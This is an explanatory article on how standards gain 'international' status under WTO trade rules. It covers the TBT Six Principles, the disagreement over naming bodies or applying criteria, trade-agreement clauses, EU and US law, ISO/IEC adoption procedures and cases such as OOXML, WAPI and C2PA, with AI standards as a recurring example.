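*Transparency* requires the body to make essential information easy to obtain. This means announcing the project, publishing its work programme, circulating a draft and publishing the final text promptly. Interested parties must have an "adequate period of time" to comment in writing, and the committee must take the comments into account. The principle sets no number of days, though a separate code in the TBT Agreement, for national and regional standards bodies, sets a minimum of 60. The right to comment extends at least to interested parties in the territories of the body's own members, which would be of little help to outsiders if the membership were small.

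*Openness* means that the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join a standards organization without discrimination and take part in policy as well as drafting. For example, they must be able to help decide whether to write a transcription standard and what it should cover. The principle does not require either national delegations, as in ISO, or direct membership, as in IEEE.

*Impartiality and consensus* requires the standards body to give all relevant bodies a meaningful chance to contribute, and not to favour a particular supplier, country or region. *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) lists where favouritism can enter, including fees, the treatment of submissions, access to documents, how the committee decides and later revisions of the text. If one company supplied all the test recordings and wrote the scoring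 rules, its competitors could object even if they had seats on the committee. Consensus among standards bodies usually means no sustained opposition on important points, and does not require unanimity.

*Effectiveness and relevance* means that a standard should respond to the needs of regulators and markets, reflect current science, and leave room for innovation. Where possible it should specify performance instead of design, so the transcription standard would define how to count errors without prescribing a type of neural network. The body should review its standards regularly, which is demanding in AI because a test can become too easy within a year. A standard should also not give preference to the characteristics of one country. A transcription test that used only recordings of American speakers would favour software trained on American speech and be of little use to a regulator in Nigeria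 or Scotland.

Under the principle of *coherence*, international bodies should cooperate and avoid duplicating or overlapping with one another's work. If another body had already begun a transcription test, the two should coordinate. ISO and the IEC coordinate their AI work through their joint subcommittee, SC 42. The principle does not specify which body should give way when several want to work on the same subject, and no one has the power to make any of them stop.

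The *development dimension* expects standards bodies to take into account the constraints that poorer countries face in taking part. A speech laboratory in Ghana might need remote meetings, lower fees or help with travel. Its absence would also weaken the standard in other ways, because a committee without African members is less likely to be impartial or to collect African voices. In 2009 the TBT Committee acknowledged progress in developing countries' participation, but noted that many still lacked the money and technical capacity. Under Article 12.4 of the Agreement, other members should not expect developing countries to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

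A body can meet the formal test of openness even if attendance is very uneven. A committee that any country may join, but in which a dozen rich countries do the work, is in a better legal position than a closed treaty group with the same dozen members. Low attendance can still weigh against a finding that the body is recognized, and high participation costs could amount to discrimination in practice, but no ruling has established how high they would have to be.

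### Who decides

The principles address standards bodies, although the WTO's members are governments and the organisation has no authority over ISO, IEEE or any other standards body. McDaniels and colleagues, all WTO staff, call this remarkable. They add that the TBT Committee has no role in monitoring compliance. The Committee has done little more than encourage members to promote the principles and invite standards bodies to describe their experience with them.

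Standards bodies therefore declare their own compliance with the Six Principles, as ISO, the IEC, IEEE, ASTM International and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) each do. A newer example is *UL Standards and Engagement's Adherence to the WTO Principles* (2024), in which an American non-profit that writes safety standards describes its own compliance. Such a declaration takes little effort to make, and no outside auditor verifies it. It has some value because rivals and governments can compare it with the body's published procedures, but it does not confer any status.

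Governments can give the principles more force between themselves. McDaniels and colleagues examined 260 regional trade agreements and found that the parties committed to applying the principles in about a quarter of them. These commitments bind the governments that signed them but not the standards bodies.

The TBT system has no application procedure for international status, no register of international standardizing bodies and no certificate. Two existing arrangements can resemble approval but do not confer international status. National and regional standards bodies can accept the Agreement's Code of Good Practice and notify an information centre run by ISO and the IEC, but this concerns their conduct as national or regional bodies. Some international standards organisations also attend the TBT Committee as observers, as the WTO explains, but this implies no judgement about their standards.

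Whether a standard counts as international is settled only when one government contests its status and a dispute panel rules. The complaining government has to show that the standard is international. The ruling applies to that standard in that case and formally binds only the parties, though later panels tend to follow the reasoning. Outside a dispute, a government can deny in the TBT Committee that a body's work counts, as the United States did with the UN aviation agency over lithium batteries, and no one there can overrule it. A regulator deciding today whether to follow a new AI standard has to estimate how a panel would rule, and most standards will never come before one.

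### Named bodies for food, animals and plants

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, names the bodies whose standards count as international. For food safety it names the Codex Alimentarius Commission and specifies the subjects, including additives, pesticide residues and hygiene. For animal health it names the International Office of Epizootics, now the World Organisation for Animal Health, and for plant health it names the secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention. FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements* reprints the agreement's text.

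A health measure that conforms to one of these bodies' standards is presumed lawful, and the government does not have to prove that the body is open or recognised. For matters outside the three bodies' remit, the agreement's committee can identify other international organisations if they are open to all WTO members. The committee decides by consensus, so any member can block an addition. As the judges noted in the tuna case, the committee had not identified any such organisations by 2012.

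The list gives certainty but makes it hard for a newcomer to gain the same status. It also covers only health matters. When Peru relied on the Codex standard for sardines, the dispute concerned the name on the tin, so the case fell under the TBT Agreement, which gives Codex no special position. WTO members have disagreed for years about whether the organization should name bodies for other products too.

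### A checklist

These questions apply to any body and to any document it has issued.

1. Is the document a standard? It should give rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes, for repeated use, and compliance should be voluntary. A declaration of broad principles may fail here.
2. Did an identifiable body approve it? The body needs specific tasks and a defined composition, but no constitution or staff of its own.
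3. Could the relevant body of any WTO member have joined, from the choice of subject to the final text? If joining required an invitation, look for proof that the invitation was automatic. A closed stage is likely to be fatal.
4. Do the conditions of membership put some countries at a disadvantage in practice? Check the fees, the voting rules and whether members can take part remotely.
5. Who recognises the body's work? Count the countries that took part, then look for governments and national standards bodies outside that group that use or accept the standard.
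6. Do the body's records show that it followed the Six Principles for this standard? Published drafts and replies to comments are better evidence than a general declaration.
7. Did the body adopt the standard by consensus and make it available to the public? The judges have not decided whether either is essential, so a "no" is a weakness that an opponent could use.

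## Naming bodies or applying criteria

Governments have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether trade rules should name the bodies whose standards count as international. One camp, centred on the European Union, wants the rules to name ISO, the IEC and the ITU, whose members represent countries. The other, led by the United States, wants any body to count if it follows the Six Principles, including private associations such as ASTM International and IEEE. The WTO has never settled the matter, so both camps have written their preferences into trade agreements and domestic law. For AI, naming those three bodies would give every standard from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, international status on publication, while a competing IEEE standard would not have that status regardless of its quality.

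### The case for a list

Suppose an official in a small country is drafting a safety rule for electric heaters. If trade rules named the IEC, she would look in its catalogue. Under the Six Principles, she would have to search the standards of many bodies and judge each body's procedures. She might find two bodies that had followed the principles but published contradictory standards. Whichever standard she chose, a manufacturer who had built heaters to the other would have to redesign them, an expense that international standards exist largely to avoid.

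Supporters of a list also argue that it protects national representation. ISO expects each national member to consult domestic companies, regulators and consumer groups and then present one national position. A government that dislikes the position knows which body is responsible, whereas it has no national representative in an association that individuals and firms join directly. This argument is weaker in countries where the national member is a private association that relies on large firms for money and experts.

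European industry also has a practical interest in trade rules that name ISO and the IEC, because other countries would then have to start from documents that many European firms already follow. CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations for general and electrical standards, cooperate with ISO and the IEC and adopt many of their texts. EESC's *Expert hearing* (2026), a record of a March meeting at an EU advisory committee, includes the view of the employers' federation BusinessEurope that the link between EU and ISO standards is essential to keeping the global market from fragmenting.

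### The case for criteria

The American side replies that naming a body means approving everything it has published or ever will publish, including standards that are out of date or suit only some countries. It argues that a regulator should be free to choose a better document from elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a list of named bodies, but it does less to support the Six Principles, which mostly test how a body works, because a committee can follow every procedure and still write a poor standard.

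Speed also matters, because an ISO standard typically takes about three years, which may be longer than a test of AI models stays useful. The process is slow partly because national members vote at several stages. An association that answers only to its own members can publish sooner, and the possibility that it will puts pressure on ISO to hurry.

American firms also object to ISO's voting rules, which give the United States one vote and the 27 EU countries one each. European countries do not always vote together, but an American company can reasonably prefer a committee where its engineer's vote counts as much as a Siemens engineer's.

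The United States has its own interest in applying criteria, since ASTM International, IEEE, ASME and UL Standards & Engagement are all American in origin and would be missing from a list of ISO, the IEC and the ITU. The US government does not deny that ISO and IEC standards are international, and the disagreement is mainly about whether other bodies' standards are too.

Another problem with criteria is that, outside a formal dispute, the government whose regulation is being challenged applies them. That government has a strong incentive to decide that a standard fails the criteria if its own producers do not meet the standard.

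### The Doha talks

In 2001 trade ministers launched the Doha Round and told negotiators to reduce tariffs and other barriers to trade in industrial goods. McDaniels and colleagues recount that one group of WTO members proposed naming the relevant standardizing bodies in the new rules. They expected this to draw more countries into the same committees and reduce needless differences between national regulations. Another group wanted the rules to name no bodies, because it thought regulators should examine the standard and not the body that wrote it.

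Negotiators discussed the Six Principles as a possible compromise, but a text that relied on the principles and named no bodies would have given the American side most of what it wanted. The American side could also more easily accept the talks failing, because the TBT Agreement already had no list of bodies. The talks on industrial goods wound down without a decision, and by 2018 nobody at the WTO was still discussing the question.

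### Olive oil

A dispute in the TBT Committee shows why neither listing standards bodies nor setting criteria for them settles disagreements over standards. The EU graded olive oil by the standards of the International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body based in Madrid. The dispute concerned limits on fatty acids, which laboratories measure to detect added cheaper oils. The proportions of these acids also vary naturally with climate and olive variety, so a limit that suits Spanish oil can exclude pure oil from elsewhere.

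According to Wijkström and McDaniels, the United States argued that the Council was not an internationally recognised standard-setter because its grading standard reflected input only from its European and Mediterranean members. The EU complained that American grades departed from those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The two sides accused each other of ignoring international standards, but they were referring to standards from different bodies.

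The American objection fits the Six Principles well, since the principles warn against standards that favour the characteristics of particular countries. But the United States was judging a body it did not belong to, on behalf of growers who would benefit if that body were rejected. The EU's position was also awkward, because the body it relied on was not ISO, the IEC or the ITU, and few countries outside the olive trade had any reason to join it.

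Agreeing to use Codex would not have settled the matter either, because Codex was still working on its own olive oil standard and part of the quarrel was whether to include the Council's limits. A list naming Codex would have moved the dispute into the Codex committee. That might still be an improvement, because every WTO member can join Codex and argue there, whereas a complaint in the TBT Committee may go unanswered for years.

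### Clauses in trade agreements

Governments that could not agree in Geneva could still make promises to one another in regional trade agreements. McDaniels and colleagues examined 260 of these agreements, of which 200 had provisions on technical barriers to trade. In 55 of those 200 (27%, or about a fifth of all 260), the parties committed themselves to the Six Principles. Only eleven agreements named bodies, six for products in general and five for a single sector, usually electrical goods.

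Most agreements therefore take no side, and those that do divide between the two camps. The United States had included the Six Principles in ten agreements, 83% of those it had signed that covered technical barriers to trade. The EU had included them in three, or 10%, although its 2002 agreement with Chile was the first anywhere to cite them.

In 41 of the 55 agreements, the parties promise to use the principles to "determine" whether an international standard exists. This turns advice to standards bodies into a test that governments apply to standards written by others. None of the agreements explains how to apply the test or what to do if the parties disagree.

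The EU's agreement with South Korea, which took effect in 2011, uses both approaches. The parties "have regard to" the Six Principles in its general provisions. Its annex on electronics names ISO, the IEC and the ITU as the relevant international standard-setting bodies for electrical safety and electromagnetic compatibility (preventing devices from interfering with one another). The EU and Korea must use any relevant standards from these bodies as a basis for their own standards, regulations and testing procedures. They must also ensure that their standards bodies take part in the three organisations' work. A joint committee can add other bodies to the list.

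Korea's agreement with the United States commits it to the American test, the Six Principles. The two commitments rarely conflict, because an IEC standard will normally satisfy the Six Principles too. They would conflict if an American association published a rival standard for the same device and the United States insisted that the rival was also international.

The EU's 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom treats standards from ISO, the IEC, the ITU and Codex as the relevant international ones. Another body's standard can count only if that body followed the Six Principles and sought consensus among national delegations or governments. An IEEE standard for testing AI would not qualify even if IEEE had followed all Six Principles, because IEEE has no national delegations.

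The United States once accepted a list of international standards bodies in the North American Free Trade Agreement, in force from 1994, which named ISO, the IEC, the ITU, Codex and two UN agencies and let the parties designate others. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced it in 2020, has no list. Under Article 11.4, the parties must use the Six Principles to identify international standards and may not add criteria of their own. They are explicitly barred from considering where a standards body is based, whether it is governmental, or whether it limits participation to delegations. Each of these had been used as an argument against American bodies.

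| Agreement | Bodies named | How another body's standard can count |
|---|---|---|
| NAFTA (1994) | ISO, IEC, ITU, Codex, WHO, FAO | The parties designate the body |
| EU–Korea, electronics annex (2011) | ISO, IEC, ITU | A joint committee adds the body |
| Switzerland–China (2014) | ISO, IEC, ITU, Codex | Not specified, but the list is open |
| US–Mexico–Canada (2020) | None | The body followed the Six Principles |
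| EU–UK (2020) | ISO, IEC, ITU, Codex | The body followed the Six Principles and sought consensus among national delegations or governments |

The same standard can therefore count as international in trade between Mexico and Canada but not between France and Britain. These clauses bind only the countries that signed them. A WTO panel would still apply the test from the tuna case, which does not require a standards body to be on a list or to have national delegations.

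The American reciprocal trade agreements of 2025 and 2026, which other governments negotiated under the threat of higher tariffs, partly avoid the question of whether to name bodies or apply criteria. In a framework announced with the United States in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to accept vehicles that meet American federal safety and emissions rules. In a November 2025 framework, which preceded a full agreement in 2026, Argentina agreed to admit, without further conformity assessment, American goods that comply with "U.S. or international standards".

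Because the Argentine text says "or", an American standard is enough, and an American exporter whose product meets an applicable ASTM standard need not show that ASTM is an international body. The United States gave no matching promise about Argentine standards. Other exporting countries may object under the equal-treatment rule in Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, for example if Argentina still tests a Brazilian manufacturer's goods that meet the same ASTM standard.

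### Domestic law in Brussels and Washington

Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines an international standard as one adopted by an international standardisation body, and defines those bodies as ISO, the IEC and the ITU. An IEEE or ASTM document is not an international standard under this regulation, no matter how many countries use it. For public purchasing of information technology, separate provisions let the Commission identify specifications from other organisations that public buyers may cite, if the organisations meet criteria such as openness, consensus and transparency. The EU has therefore used criteria in its own law for some purposes while resisting them in trade talks.

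On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists the pressures behind the proposal, including poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies such as software. The Commission estimates that its changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

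The Commission sends its requests for standards to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the proposal would also let it send them to other designated bodies after consulting those three. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a commentary by a Greek open-technology organisation, calls this perhaps the most significant change, because organisations without formal recognition write many of the most important standards in computing. An American-founded association might then draft a document that supports EU law. The change would not by itself move the EU to the American position, though, because permission to draft for the Commission does not mean that a body's existing standards are accepted as international.

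Other parts of the proposal are less open. The regulation would keep alignment with international standards as the principle but explicitly permit departures from them, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. The EU could also decide case by case to limit the drafting of standards for sensitive products to participants from the EU and like-minded countries. An EU official quoted in the report described a global race over standards in which China was investing heavily, and the Commission is concerned that Europe still lacks its own standards for AI and batteries.

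Even if EU law permitted a restricted committee, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement would still bind the EU. A European standard from such a committee would also be unlikely to become the international reference unless ISO or the IEC reopened the text to everyone.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to adopt the proposal. On 3 December, small-business groups called for changes to it in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They want a stronger role for small firms, which often cannot spare an engineer for years of committee meetings.

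American law has no such list. The main instrument is Circular A-119 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, last substantially revised in 2016. It directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be impractical or contrary to law. A body qualifies if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals, and consensus. The requirements for balance and appeals are more specific than anything in the Six Principles.

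The circular is only a partial counterpart of the EU definition, because it mainly governs which standards American agencies should use, and a purely national standard can qualify. It directs agencies to consider international standards too, but they need not choose ISO over an American association. Congress likewise used ASTM's toy standard rather than ISO's.

For trade purposes, the United States applies the Six Principles directly. *What are International Standards?*, an information sheet from the US Commerce Department's Trade Compliance Center, explains that the United States and its recent free trade partners agreed to use the Committee's principles to decide whether an international standard exists.

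### China and developing countries

China's trade agreements with Switzerland and South Korea both name standards bodies. Under the Swiss agreement, standards from ISO, the IEC, the ITU and Codex "shall be considered relevant international standards" under Article 2.4. Two agreements are thin evidence of a general policy, but naming bodies makes sense for China. It has a seat in each of these organisations, and a government agency represents it in ISO, so it can coordinate what its experts propose and how it votes, whereas in American associations its companies take part as individual members.

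China also has a lasting aim of influencing international standards. StandICT.eu's *European and Chinese standardisation investments* (2026), a case study from an EU-funded project, traces how Beijing built standards into its five-year plans and industrial strategies. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, argues that China has proactively made standards since 2018 and seeks to embed its own in the world economy. If it succeeds inside ISO and the IEC, a list naming those bodies would oblige other governments to start from texts that Chinese engineers had shaped. The EU might then become less attached to these bodies, and its proposal to permit departures from international standards suggests that it is already preparing for that.

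Developing countries have not united behind either approach. Mexico's agreements with Peru and Uruguay name bodies, as does Panama's agreement with its Central American neighbours. By 2017, Chile had put the Six Principles into 13 agreements, more than any other country, and Peru had put them into ten. Peru has therefore used both approaches, and Mexico has since accepted the American formula in its agreement with the United States and Canada.

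Their agreements may reflect their partners' preferences more than their own. Nine of Peru's ten commitments to the Six Principles use the same wording as the American agreements, and a country negotiating for access to a large market seldom uses its bargaining power on a definition of standards. Such a country also has reasons to prefer either approach. A ministry with three standards officials can follow the IEC more easily than a dozen private associations, and the country has a vote there. But if no one from the country could afford to attend, the Six Principles, unlike a list of named bodies, give it a ground for objecting to the result, because they require bodies to take account of poorer countries' constraints.

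### The G20 meeting of 2026

The United States made its case at a G20 ministerial meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. In closing remarks reported by the Indian news agency IANS, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that standards and regulations should not be "disguised as barriers to trade". He wanted private companies to help turn established industry practice into international standards. This is the American position at its plainest, since it gives the central role to the firms that build the technology and no special role to national delegations. An industry practice would still have to go through an open process to meet the Six Principles.

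The ministers' joint text, the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement, was milder. In its section on standards and AI, the ministers recognise the importance of "open, transparent, and inclusive development of standards" for small businesses in trade and affirm that standards and regulations should avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. They name no standards body and do not mention the Six Principles, although their adjectives resemble some of them. The section also omits consensus and the duplication of standards, the concerns that supporters of a list raise most often. Both camps could sign it without conceding anything, but its emphasis on open markets and competition is closer to the American view.

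Lutnick and the ministers also proposed using AI to compare standards. Software could, for example, match the tests in two countries' toy standards clause by clause and show where a product that passes one would also pass the other. Lutnick suggested that such comparisons could reduce reliance on each government's own judgement of whether foreign products were safe. If they worked, regulators might focus more on what a standard achieves than on who wrote it, and exporters could avoid some repeat testing.

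Comparing standards cannot settle cases where they differ because countries accept different risks. Article 2.4 would also still require a regulator to identify which standard, if either, was international. On AI, the ministers encouraged one another to advance "measurement science" and affirmed that consumers, through free competition, will determine which models best meet their needs. They did not assign anyone to write international tests.

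## How private standards gain international status

A group of companies can seek international status for a standard it has written by persuading ISO or the IEC to adopt it, or by claiming that its own procedures already meet the Six Principles. Adoption gives more certainty, because a text that ISO publishes under its own number counts as international under EU law and under trade agreements that name ISO, while the same text under the group's own name usually does not. For adoption, however, the group must win a vote of national standards bodies, most of which had no part in writing the standard.

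Until October 2026, ISO and the IEC had two main adoption procedures: the fast track and, in information technology only, the transposition of "publicly available specifications". A single adoption process replaced both on 5 October, as ISO (2026) had announced in a circular that May. The older procedures still matter because all the contests described below took place under them.

### The procedures before October 2026

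A publicly available specification (PAS) was a finished document from an outside organisation that met the criteria of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology and the parent of SC 42. (Confusingly, ISO and the IEC use the same name for a type of interim document that they publish themselves.) The steps appear in ISO/IEC (2024), the last edition of JTC 1's separate rulebook:

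1. The organisation applied to become a recognised submitter, describing how it was run, how cooperative it would be and how it handled patents and copyright. JTC 1's participating members, the national bodies that commit to active work on a committee, voted on the application for 12 weeks.
2. Recognition lasted two years and was renewable for five at a time. It lapsed if the organisation did not submit a first document within six months, or a year with an extension.
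3. JTC 1 put the document to a 12-week ballot of national bodies, after eight weeks for translation.
4. If the comments called for more than editorial changes, a meeting took place at least ten weeks later, and an amended text went to a final eight-week ballot.

An early guide, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (1999), set a target of about eleven months for the whole process. Only 15 organisations qualified as submitters in 2023, according to *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023), a presentation by the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that helps company groups write specifications. W3C, the consortium that writes web standards, submits only stable specifications with a clear need for formal ISO/IEC status (W3C, *Selection Process*).

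The voters had little influence over the wording. The technology consortium OASIS told one of its technical committees in a message that a ballot would go to all of JTC 1 rather than to its cybersecurity experts. OASIS would fix small errors but would not accept substantive changes, because its own members had already approved the work.

In JTC 1, the fast track did not require recognition. Any participating member could submit an existing document from any source, and so could any "category A liaison", an outside organisation that contributes to a committee's work without a vote. Each proposer decided which documents were worth submitting, so a country could put forward its own national standard, and an industry association could put forward a text that one company had largely written.

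### How the votes count

Under both the old and new rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast by national bodies are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. If only 13 participating members voted, ten votes to three would be enough, however many others abstained.

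These rules favour a well-organised proposer. Standards bodies with no expert on the subject tend to abstain, which leaves the decision to countries with an interest in it. A government that opposes a draft because the draft favours a foreign company also has to find a technical objection.

### The procedure since October 2026

The current joint rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), still allows two ways to propose a document. A committee's secretariat, a participating member or a category A liaison can propose any published document if the organisation that wrote it agrees. The organisation can also apply to the relevant committee to become a recognised submitter, which requires a two-thirds vote in an eight-week ballot. This second route is no longer limited to information technology. A group with a method for testing AI models would presumably apply to SC 42.

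The committee then holds a four-week vote on whether to begin, again with a two-thirds threshold. If it agrees, all national bodies vote on the text over 12 weeks. Voting alone takes 16 weeks, or 24 if the organisation also needs recognition, while an ordinary ISO project may take up to 36 months to reach approval.

The new process gives voters even less room to negotiate. If the draft passes and no comment requires an immediate change, ISO or the IEC publishes it unchanged, and the committee keeps the comments for a later revision. If the draft needs immediate changes, the adoption ends, although the document can enter the ordinary drafting process if its owner agreed to this at the start. The owner keeps the copyright in its original version.

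### Agreements with IEEE

IEEE has partnership agreements with the IEC, from 2002, and with ISO, from 2008. They allow joint drafting and let national bodies adopt a finished IEEE standard, which then carries both organisations' names. In a joint project, each side approves the text by its own rules. IEEE needs votes from 75% of its balloting group and approval from 75% of those who vote yes or no, while ISO or the IEC applies the two tests described above.

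Under the 2024 rules, an organisation with this kind of formal agreement could also send a draft straight to a ballot of national bodies if the relevant committee agreed. The 2026 adoption procedure does not separately provide for this, but joint work continues. An ISO (2026) list of new projects from July includes a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE proposal for a formal vocabulary of software testing, on a 36-month schedule.

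Agreements with ISO and the IEC let IEEE's engineers get an ISO or IEC number for a standard without giving up control of its text. ISO and the IEC avoid competing with a document that industry already uses. The agreements also help IEEE in Europe, where its standards do not count as international on their own.

### Claiming the status directly

A body such as ASTM International can skip these ballots and declare that it follows the Six Principles. Only its own members vote on the standard, but any government can dispute the standard's international status. The declaration is most useful with governments that already accept the American approach, and least useful in the EU.

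| Route | Who may submit | Who votes | Threshold | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption proposed within a committee | Secretariat, participating member or category A liaison | Participating members on whether to start; all national bodies on the text | Two-thirds to start; then two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and at most a quarter of all votes against | 16 weeks of ballots |
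| Adoption through a recognised submitter | The approved organisation | As above, after a vote on the organisation | As above, plus two-thirds for recognition | 24 weeks of ballots the first time |
| Joint project with IEEE | IEEE with an ISO or IEC committee | IEEE's balloting group and national bodies | 75% in IEEE; the two ISO/IEC tests | Up to three years |
| Direct claim | Any body that says it meets the Six Principles | The body's own members | The body's own rules | As long as its own process takes |

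### OpenDocument against Office Open XML

OpenDocument is a file format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OASIS developed it from the format of a free competitor to Microsoft Office and submitted it to JTC 1 as a publicly available specification. National bodies approved it in May 2006 without opposition.

OpenDocument's status as an international standard mattered because governments buy a lot of office software. In 2005 Massachusetts announced that state agencies would have to save documents in open formats, which included OpenDocument but not Microsoft's formats. The TBT Agreement does not cover purchasing specifications, but under the WTO's separate Government Procurement Agreement, signatory governments must base such specifications on international standards where appropriate. For a while, OpenDocument was the only international standard for editable office documents,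 so a ministry that required it could defend the choice as neutral.

Microsoft took its own new format, Office Open XML, to Ecma International, an industry association with liaison status in JTC 1. Ecma approved the roughly 6,000-page text and submitted it to the fast track. National bodies from 104 countries could vote, including 41 participating members of JTC 1, according to the ISO release reprinted in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). The draft failed both approval tests in the ballot, which closed in September 2007, with 53% of participating members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against.

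Companies had decided many of these national positions. BetaNews' *US INCITS Votes to Approve OOXML With Comments* (2007) reported that the executive board of the responsible committee in the United States voted 12 to 3 to support the draft with comments. Apple, the storage company EMC and the Department of Homeland Security voted in favour. IBM, which was a leading supporter of OpenDocument, voted against, as did Oracle and a standards consultancy. The Swedish standards body cancelled its vote because one company had voted more than once, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered business partners incentives to join the Swedish committee.

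The draft passed because JTC 1's rules at the time let national bodies change their votes. They had 30 days to do so after a meeting in February 2008 dealt with the comments, as Quality Digest explains. Support among participating members rose to 75% and opposition fell to 14% of all votes, according to ISO (2008). The standards bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but none won the necessary two-thirds support on the ISO and IEC management boards (Quality Digest).

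The same draft would not have survived this way under later rules. By 2024, a fast-track draft that failed its first ballot was rejected outright, and since October 2026 such a draft has been able to proceed only through the ordinary drafting process.

Once Office Open XML, like OpenDocument, was an ISO/IEC standard, purchasing officers could no longer exclude Microsoft's format for not being international. Governments could still choose OpenDocument, as the British government did in 2014 for sharing editable documents, but neither side could argue that trade rules required governments to prefer its format. Customers had to deal with both formats, which is the duplication that the coherence principle is supposed to prevent.

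### WAPI against Wi-Fi

WAPI is a Chinese method for securing wireless networks. China announced in 2003 that wireless equipment sold there would have to use it. The requirement had a sound technical reason, since Wi-Fi's original security was easy to break. But foreign manufacturers would have had to obtain the encryption from designated Chinese companies, some of which competed with them, and the Chinese government kept the algorithm secret. After American protests, China suspended the requirement in 2004.

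China then submitted WAPI to the JTC 1 fast track to make it an international standard. IEEE had repaired Wi-Fi's security with an amendment, 802.11i, which entered the fast track through the British standards body. In March 2006 more than four-fifths of the votes supported the IEEE text, while fewer than a third supported WAPI. China accused IEEE of misconduct and appealed without success. It proposed WAPI again in 2009 and later withdrew it.

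If China had won, it could have presented a compulsory WAPI rule as following an international standard, and might have claimed the presumption in Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement. After its defeat, China had only a national standard, and the American and European governments could cite an international one against it.

China still obtained much of what it wanted in its own market. It later required mobile phones that used Wi-Fi to support WAPI too. The first iPhone officially sold in mainland China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and Apple added both Wi-Fi and WAPI the following year. The United States and the EU objected in the TBT Committee, where China replied that it needed both standards because the international one alone was not secure enough, as Wijkström and McDaniels record. Unlike the EU's sardine rule, which contradicted its international standard, China's requirement kept the international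 standard and added to it. No WTO panel decided whether the addition was lawful.

### Who gets their way in ISO and the IEC

Companies can have unequal influence over international standards even when their countries have equal votes. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe about international standard-setting. They asked, among other things, how early the firms learned of new proposals, how successfully they influenced the result and how much it cost them to change their products afterwards.

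European firms generally did better than American ones. Money and technical skill were necessary but did not explain the difference, which Büthe and Mattli attribute to how well each country's standards system fits the structure of ISO and the IEC. In Germany, firms work through one national body, DIN, which passes information down quickly and presents a single position internationally. In the United States, hundreds of standards organisations compete, and the national member, ANSI, coordinates them only loosely. American firms tended to learn of proposals after others had made the main choices, and then faced higher switching costs.

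Büthe and Mattli's survey findings weaken the American complaint that the EU wins because it has 27 votes. If the findings are right, the American disadvantage arises long before the vote, and a more coordinated American system would remove part of it. However, firms may misjudge their own influence, and the survey took place before China became a major force in these committees. It also covered manufacturing, while American companies are much stronger in information technology. Adoption procedures help them there, because a consortium can settle the text among its own members and bring ISO a finished document, as happened with Office Open XML.

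*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that relying on industry for AI standards creates a "democratic deficit", because many of the decisions concern values, such as how to weigh innovation against harm to particular groups. It proposes that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to enforce them. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such standards would govern. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, reported in October 2026 that AI standards committees consist overwhelmingly of company representatives and that "civil society is barely there", which it attributed to the time and technical knowledge that participation requires.

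ISO and the IEC reply that their procedures protect the Six Principles. Committee leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition, members can appeal, and committees should consider the needs of countries that are not taking part. National bodies can also reject a company's text, as they did with WAPI and, at first, with Office Open XML. ISO adds in its circular that the new adoption process meets WTO requirements on consensus.

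That reply is convincing for documents that ISO's own committees write, but less convincing for documents that ISO adopts from elsewhere. A recognised submitter has to meet criteria about its organisation, but a participating member can use its own criteria to propose a document, even one written by a closed group. Under the tuna ruling, a standard has to be open at every stage of its development. An opponent could argue that a text drafted by a closed group does not become open when ISO members vote on it. ISO could answer that all its members were free to reject the text. No panel has decided the point.

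### Content Credentials

The main AI-related case is the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its Content Credentials record where a picture, video or sound file came from and whether someone edited it or generated it with AI. The camera or program attaches a signed record to the file, and a digital fingerprint links the record to the content so that later tampering can be detected. The record cannot establish that a picture is truthful, and anyone can remove it.

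C2PA is a Joint Development Foundation project run by a steering committee of technology and media companies. DCMI, which maintains a widely used vocabulary for describing documents, says that C2PA's drafting is open and that it has thousands of member organisations. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). WITNESS chairs the task force that examines how people could misuse the specification.

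The specification went to ISO's committee on document formats, outside JTC 1, as draft standard ISO/DIS 22144. In January 2025 ISO's *Authenticity of Information — Content Credentials* listed it in the enquiry phase, when national bodies vote on a draft. It was on the fast track, so a positive vote could have led straight to publication. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records that one association of information scientists voted no when consulted. The association objected to the draft's citation of an outdated edition of another standard, not to the technical details.

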